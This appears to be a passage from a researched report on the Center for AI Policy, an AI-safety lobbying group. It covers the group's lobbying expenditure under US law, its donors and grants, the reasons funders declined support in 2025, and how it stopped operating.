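Much of CAIP's other work helped its lobbyists but wasn't lobbying under the LDA. CAIP published op-eds and papers partly because congressional staffers who had read about CAIP in the news were more likely to accept a meeting and listen with an open mind. Its weekly newsletter went to more than 2,000 followers, but material distributed to the public is not a lobbying contact, even if a congressional staffer reads it. CAIP also held panels on subjects such as AI and music, mainly to meet staffers who had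 never heard of the organization. Employees' time chatting at these panels might not count as lobbying, but a follow-up meeting about the model bill would.

Organising volunteers raises the same difficulty. Students who came to Washington to speak to Congress were not CAIP's paid lobbyists, so their time did not count. An employee who prepared them might have to count hours that supported CAIP's own meetings with the same offices, but not hours spent building student groups around the country. Green-Lowe said nearly the whole organisation existed to influence Congress, but the 19 per cent is an estimate of only the part that met a narrower legal definition.

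CAIP's total expenses for 2024 are missing, so lobbying's share of them cannot be calculated. Impala's expense figure of $301,500 probably covers seven months of 2023, so dividing the $281,964 of lobbying reported for all of 2024 by it would give a misleading 94 per cent. The $50,000 that CAIP probably reported for lobbying in the last quarter of 2023 is about 17 per cent of Impala's figure. That is close to the share for 2025, but it depends on two inferences and leaves out any lobbying CAIP paid for before it registered.

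CAIP spent a fifth of its budget on lobbying, more than a charity of the same size could have spent. At the rate of the first half of 2025, CAIP would have reported about $304,000 in a full year, while the numerical test would allow a charity with its budget about $230,000. The comparison is approximate because the tax definition of lobbying also covers appeals to the public. A charity may spend only a quarter of its limit on such appeals, which could have made it harder for CAIP to organise the national day of action it planned for autumn 2025, when it hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington.

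## Who funded CAIP and why the money ran out in 2025

Most of CAIP's money came from gifts by wealthy individuals whom it never named. Its only grant with a published amount was $288,000 in 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors on grants. CAIP raised money easily in 2024, but by mid-2025 it could no longer pay its staff.

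### The donors on record

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists only one recommendation for CAIP between 2021 and 2026, the $288,000 from Tallinn for general support in the 2024 round. At CAIP's 2025 costs of $133,000 a month, the money would have lasted just over two months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimated what each applicant would have received from a larger budget. It used the same calculation as the actual round, in which SFF's advisers specify how useful they think each additional sum would be to each applicant and the funder decides how much weight to give each adviser. CAIP would have received nothing if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $90,000, about three weeks' costs, if it had been $10 million larger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received $140,000 and $290,000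 respectively. Even in a good year for CAIP, SFF's advisers thought most additional money would do more good elsewhere.

SFF published these results only if they were at least $100,000 or 10 per cent of the applicant's base request. CAIP's $90,000 must therefore have been at least 10 per cent of its base request, which means CAIP asked for about $900,000 at most and received roughly a third or more of its request.

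At least some of CAIP's earliest money also came from Tallinn. On its website, CAIP acknowledged seed funding through an organisation he sponsored, probably Lightspeed Grants. *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, a Politico article from early 2024, linked CAIP and the Center for AI Safety to Lightspeed and Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, without specifying who funded whom. CAIP mentioned only the Tallinn money, so the link to Open Philanthropy probably concerned the Center for AI Safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals for the second half of 2023 include about $9.6 million in Lightspeed grants but don't list CAIP's share.

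The Politico article also reported that CAIP spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. Subtracting the later quarters from Legis1's two conflicting totals leaves either $50,000 or $98,000 for that quarter, and Politico's figure is closer to $98,000. The larger total of $531,720, which otherwise looks like a mistake, may therefore be right. Alternatively, CAIP may have amended its report after the article appeared. If the $98,000 figure is correct, lobbying made up about a third of CAIP's spending in 2023, rather than a sixth.

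CAIP called its main supporters "mid-level and major" donors. Several had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. CAIP refused money from companies that build AI software or hardware, but not from people who invest in them. Tallinn was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. In 2024, according to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after one half-hour video call.

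| Source | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation sponsored by Tallinn, probably Lightspeed Grants | Probably 2023 | Missing |
| SFF, paid by Tallinn | 2024 round | $288,000 |
| Several unnamed donors | 2024 | Six figures each; total missing |
| Other individual donors | 2023–2025 | Missing |
| Manifund appeal for the 2025 budget | Late 2024 | Missing; $20,000 short of the minimum with 11 days left |
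| Manifund appeal for a project on chemical and biological risks | May 2025 | Missing |

CAIP's first tax return reports $673,200 in revenue, none of which can be matched to a grant of known size. SFF's share of CAIP's 2024 funding is unknown without a return for that year. In June 2025, Green-Lowe said CAIP had cost its donors $2 million in total. If that round figure is about right, SFF's grant covered about a seventh of it.

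### From six-figure cheques to refusals

For most of 2024, CAIP had more trouble hiring staff than raising money to pay them. Green-Lowe estimated that he spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee and one hour raising the money for a year of that person's salary. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, rejected CAIP in March 2024 with a form letter.

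In late 2024, the Center for AI Policy had enough money to last through about the first quarter of 2025. It asked on Manifund for money to cover the rest of the year and listed a lack of funding as one way the project might fail. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning about where to give, praised CAIP there for its explicit focus on threats to humanity's survival. He encouraged foundations to support it but did not donate at that point because his budget was small.

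By May 2025, CAIP had failed to get money from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Some declined and others stopped replying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's refusal is striking because Impala lists the institute's president, Nate Soares, as a member of CAIP's board.

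Green-Lowe said CAIP's funding had fallen by more than half, but he didn't give the amounts or the exact periods he was comparing. Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund have no published grants to CAIP, so their refusals probably can't explain the fall on their own. Some of the donors who funded CAIP's work in 2024, nearly all of whom are anonymous, must have given less or nothing in 2025. Timing may also explain part of the fall, since SFF's next grants were not due until the autumn.

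CAIP had about $150,000 in cash in May, little more than a month's costs. Green-Lowe hoped for money from five places, but each had a problem:

- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, would not announce its very competitive grants until June.
- SFF had said it would limit grants to 501(c)(4)s and would probably not pay before September or October.
- The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application.
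- A private donor had promised money to a new charity that CAIP was setting up as a partner, but the Internal Revenue Service had not yet processed the paperwork.
- The second Manifund appeal was competing with dozens of other projects.

Even if all five had paid near the top of what he hoped for, CAIP would barely have covered its 2025 costs and would have started 2026 with no reserves.

Green-Lowe denied that this was a planning failure, saying he had chosen a modest team size for the money that seemed available in 2024. This is a reasonable defence of the hires he made while donors were eager, but a weaker one for any made around the new year, because CAIP reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, when it had money for only about three more months.

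### Funders' reasons for saying no

In May, Green-Lowe wrote that none of these funders had offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They said other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against CAIP. In June, he published several of their emails, and Open Philanthropy's did contain criticism. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but still too weak to meet its very high standard for 501(c)(4)s. It added that several advocacy groups were now doing good work and that there were too few donors to fund them all.

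Longview wrote in an email that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview's donors couldn't afford to fund all the better opportunities in AI policy. Macroscopic gave no reason. In April 2025, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to blur the difference between unreliable AI and AI that wipes out humanity, and might give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe denied this and pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction.

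Green-Lowe's main complaint was that Open Philanthropy relied on impressions. It did not explain how it measured political skill, or how many meetings or amended bills would have been enough. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, with published scoring rules, and wanted AI safety funders to adopt something similar. One grantmaker objected that applicants would then pursue whatever earned points, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. CAIP's count of 406 meetings illustrates this problem, because the number alone is poor evidence of influence. Clearer standards would have helped CAIP plan, but might not have changed the funding decision.

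Tristan Williams, a former colleague, was more critical of CAIP in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), writing that several people had named hiring too quickly as its most serious mistake. Some employees were a poor fit for their jobs, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. One departing team member had become less hopeful about passing major legislation within a few years and was not excited about the team.

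Williams had expected to blame funders' hostility to advocacy, but he partly changed his mind after several people who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's own shortcomings were the main problem. These people are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how much they knew. Their public silence is unsurprising because, as one commenter on the May appeal pointed out, funders have little to gain by publishing criticism of a group they reject. The commenter added that other donors should be wary when every major funder has declined to support a group.

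### Whether advocacy had lost support

If funders had turned away from political advocacy altogether, other groups should have lost money too. The table partially tests this by comparing the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists for CAIP with those for four other groups that do AI advocacy. The middle column shows grants that SFF's separate Initiative Committee recommended outside the main round.

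| Group | Main round, 2024 | Initiative Committee, 2024 | Main round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | $288,000 | None | None |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $1,000,000 | $772,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $300,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | None | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | None | None | $383,000 |
| Total | $2,101,000 | $1,300,000 | $3,306,000 |

Together, these groups received about $3.4 million in 2024 and $3.3 million in 2025. Tallinn's total support for them barely changed, but it shifted between groups, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lost about 70 per cent. Open Philanthropy also still funded advocacy. According to Williams, it made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, including for that group's 501(c)(4) work.

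SFF's 2025 list is weaker evidence about CAIP itself. CAIP had stopped operating by June, months before it expected SFF to pay, so its absence from the list may not mean that SFF's advisers had evaluated and rejected it.

SFF limited grants to 501(c)(4)s in 2025 but evidently didn't ban them, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund received its $772,000 directly. The AI Policy Institute's grant went through a charity, the Hack Foundation, so it doesn't show that SFF was willing to fund a 501(c)(4). None of the five groups appears among the grants listed for 2026, which could be because SFF tightened its limit or because the list is incomplete.

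### What had changed since 2024

Several of the proposed explanations, including the tax rules, describe conditions that already existed when CAIP was raising money easily. The rules deny donors a deduction and can endanger the status of charities that give too much to 501(c)(4)s. Williams also heard from someone familiar with the field that foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes often cannot give to 501(c)(4)s. He estimated very roughly that this rules out 38 per cent of American giving.

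Because of these rules, CAIP had few other funders to approach when its donors left. Williams's best guess was that direct advocacy on AI safety receives about $20 million a year from all sources. CAIP's minimum budget would have been 8 per cent of that.

Green-Lowe put more weight on funders' preference for research. In his series of posts *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that the movement had three AI governance researchers for every advocate, partly because academic researchers dominated the staff of the major funders. This preference may well have made it harder for CAIP to win over foundations, but it presumably existed in 2024 too, so it does not explain why CAIP's existing donors stopped giving.

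He also blamed funders for reading too much into the departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in the spring of 2024. Larsen was well connected in AI safety, and some donors may have trusted CAIP because they trusted him. The timing only partly fits this explanation, since SFF recommended its $288,000 in the second half of that year, after Larsen had left. His departure could still have mattered later, when donors who had already paid for 2024 had to decide whether to give again.

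A government-relations specialist who commented on the May appeal suggested that unfriendly press coverage, such as Politico's, had made prominent donors nervous about funding federal lobbying. Politico's article on CAIP's donors appeared in early 2024, before or while CAIP was receiving six-figure donations, and Green-Lowe thought coverage had since become much friendlier. Another commenter suspected that funders who held stakes in AI companies, or whose friends did, avoided groups that might slow those companies down. The commenter was not confident about this and noted that Tallinn had invested in Anthropic and still funded CAIP.

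Doubts about CAIP itself and competition from other advocacy groups fit the evidence better. They explain the other groups' continued funding, Open Philanthropy's email and what Williams heard from people who knew the funders. Both could also have grown between 2024 and 2025, as donors saw more of CAIP's work and had more alternatives to compare it with. The explanation remains uncertain because the individual donors of 2024, whose decisions mattered most, have not said why they stopped giving.

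### After the money ran out

CAIP did not raise enough to continue, though Williams thanked Dickens and another individual donor, Peter McCluskey, for doing their best for it at the end. In June 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that he could not pay any of the staff and that CAIP had ceased operations for the time being. He had already encouraged employees to look for other jobs. Before leaving, Williams assembled a package of CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

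Two services continued, according to an undated notice on the Center for AI Policy's website. The Policy Advocacy Network, the group's grassroots programme, kept training young AI safety advocates around the country. Green-Lowe, with help from volunteer experts, also offered congressional offices free, confidential comments on draft bills.

CAIP did not dissolve when it stopped paying staff. Green-Lowe said in June that the corporation would stay active for the foreseeable future, and the notice describes it as still a 501(c)(4). The notice also invites donors to help revive the organisation and says many former staff would be glad to return. It is undated, so CAIP's current legal status is unconfirmed.
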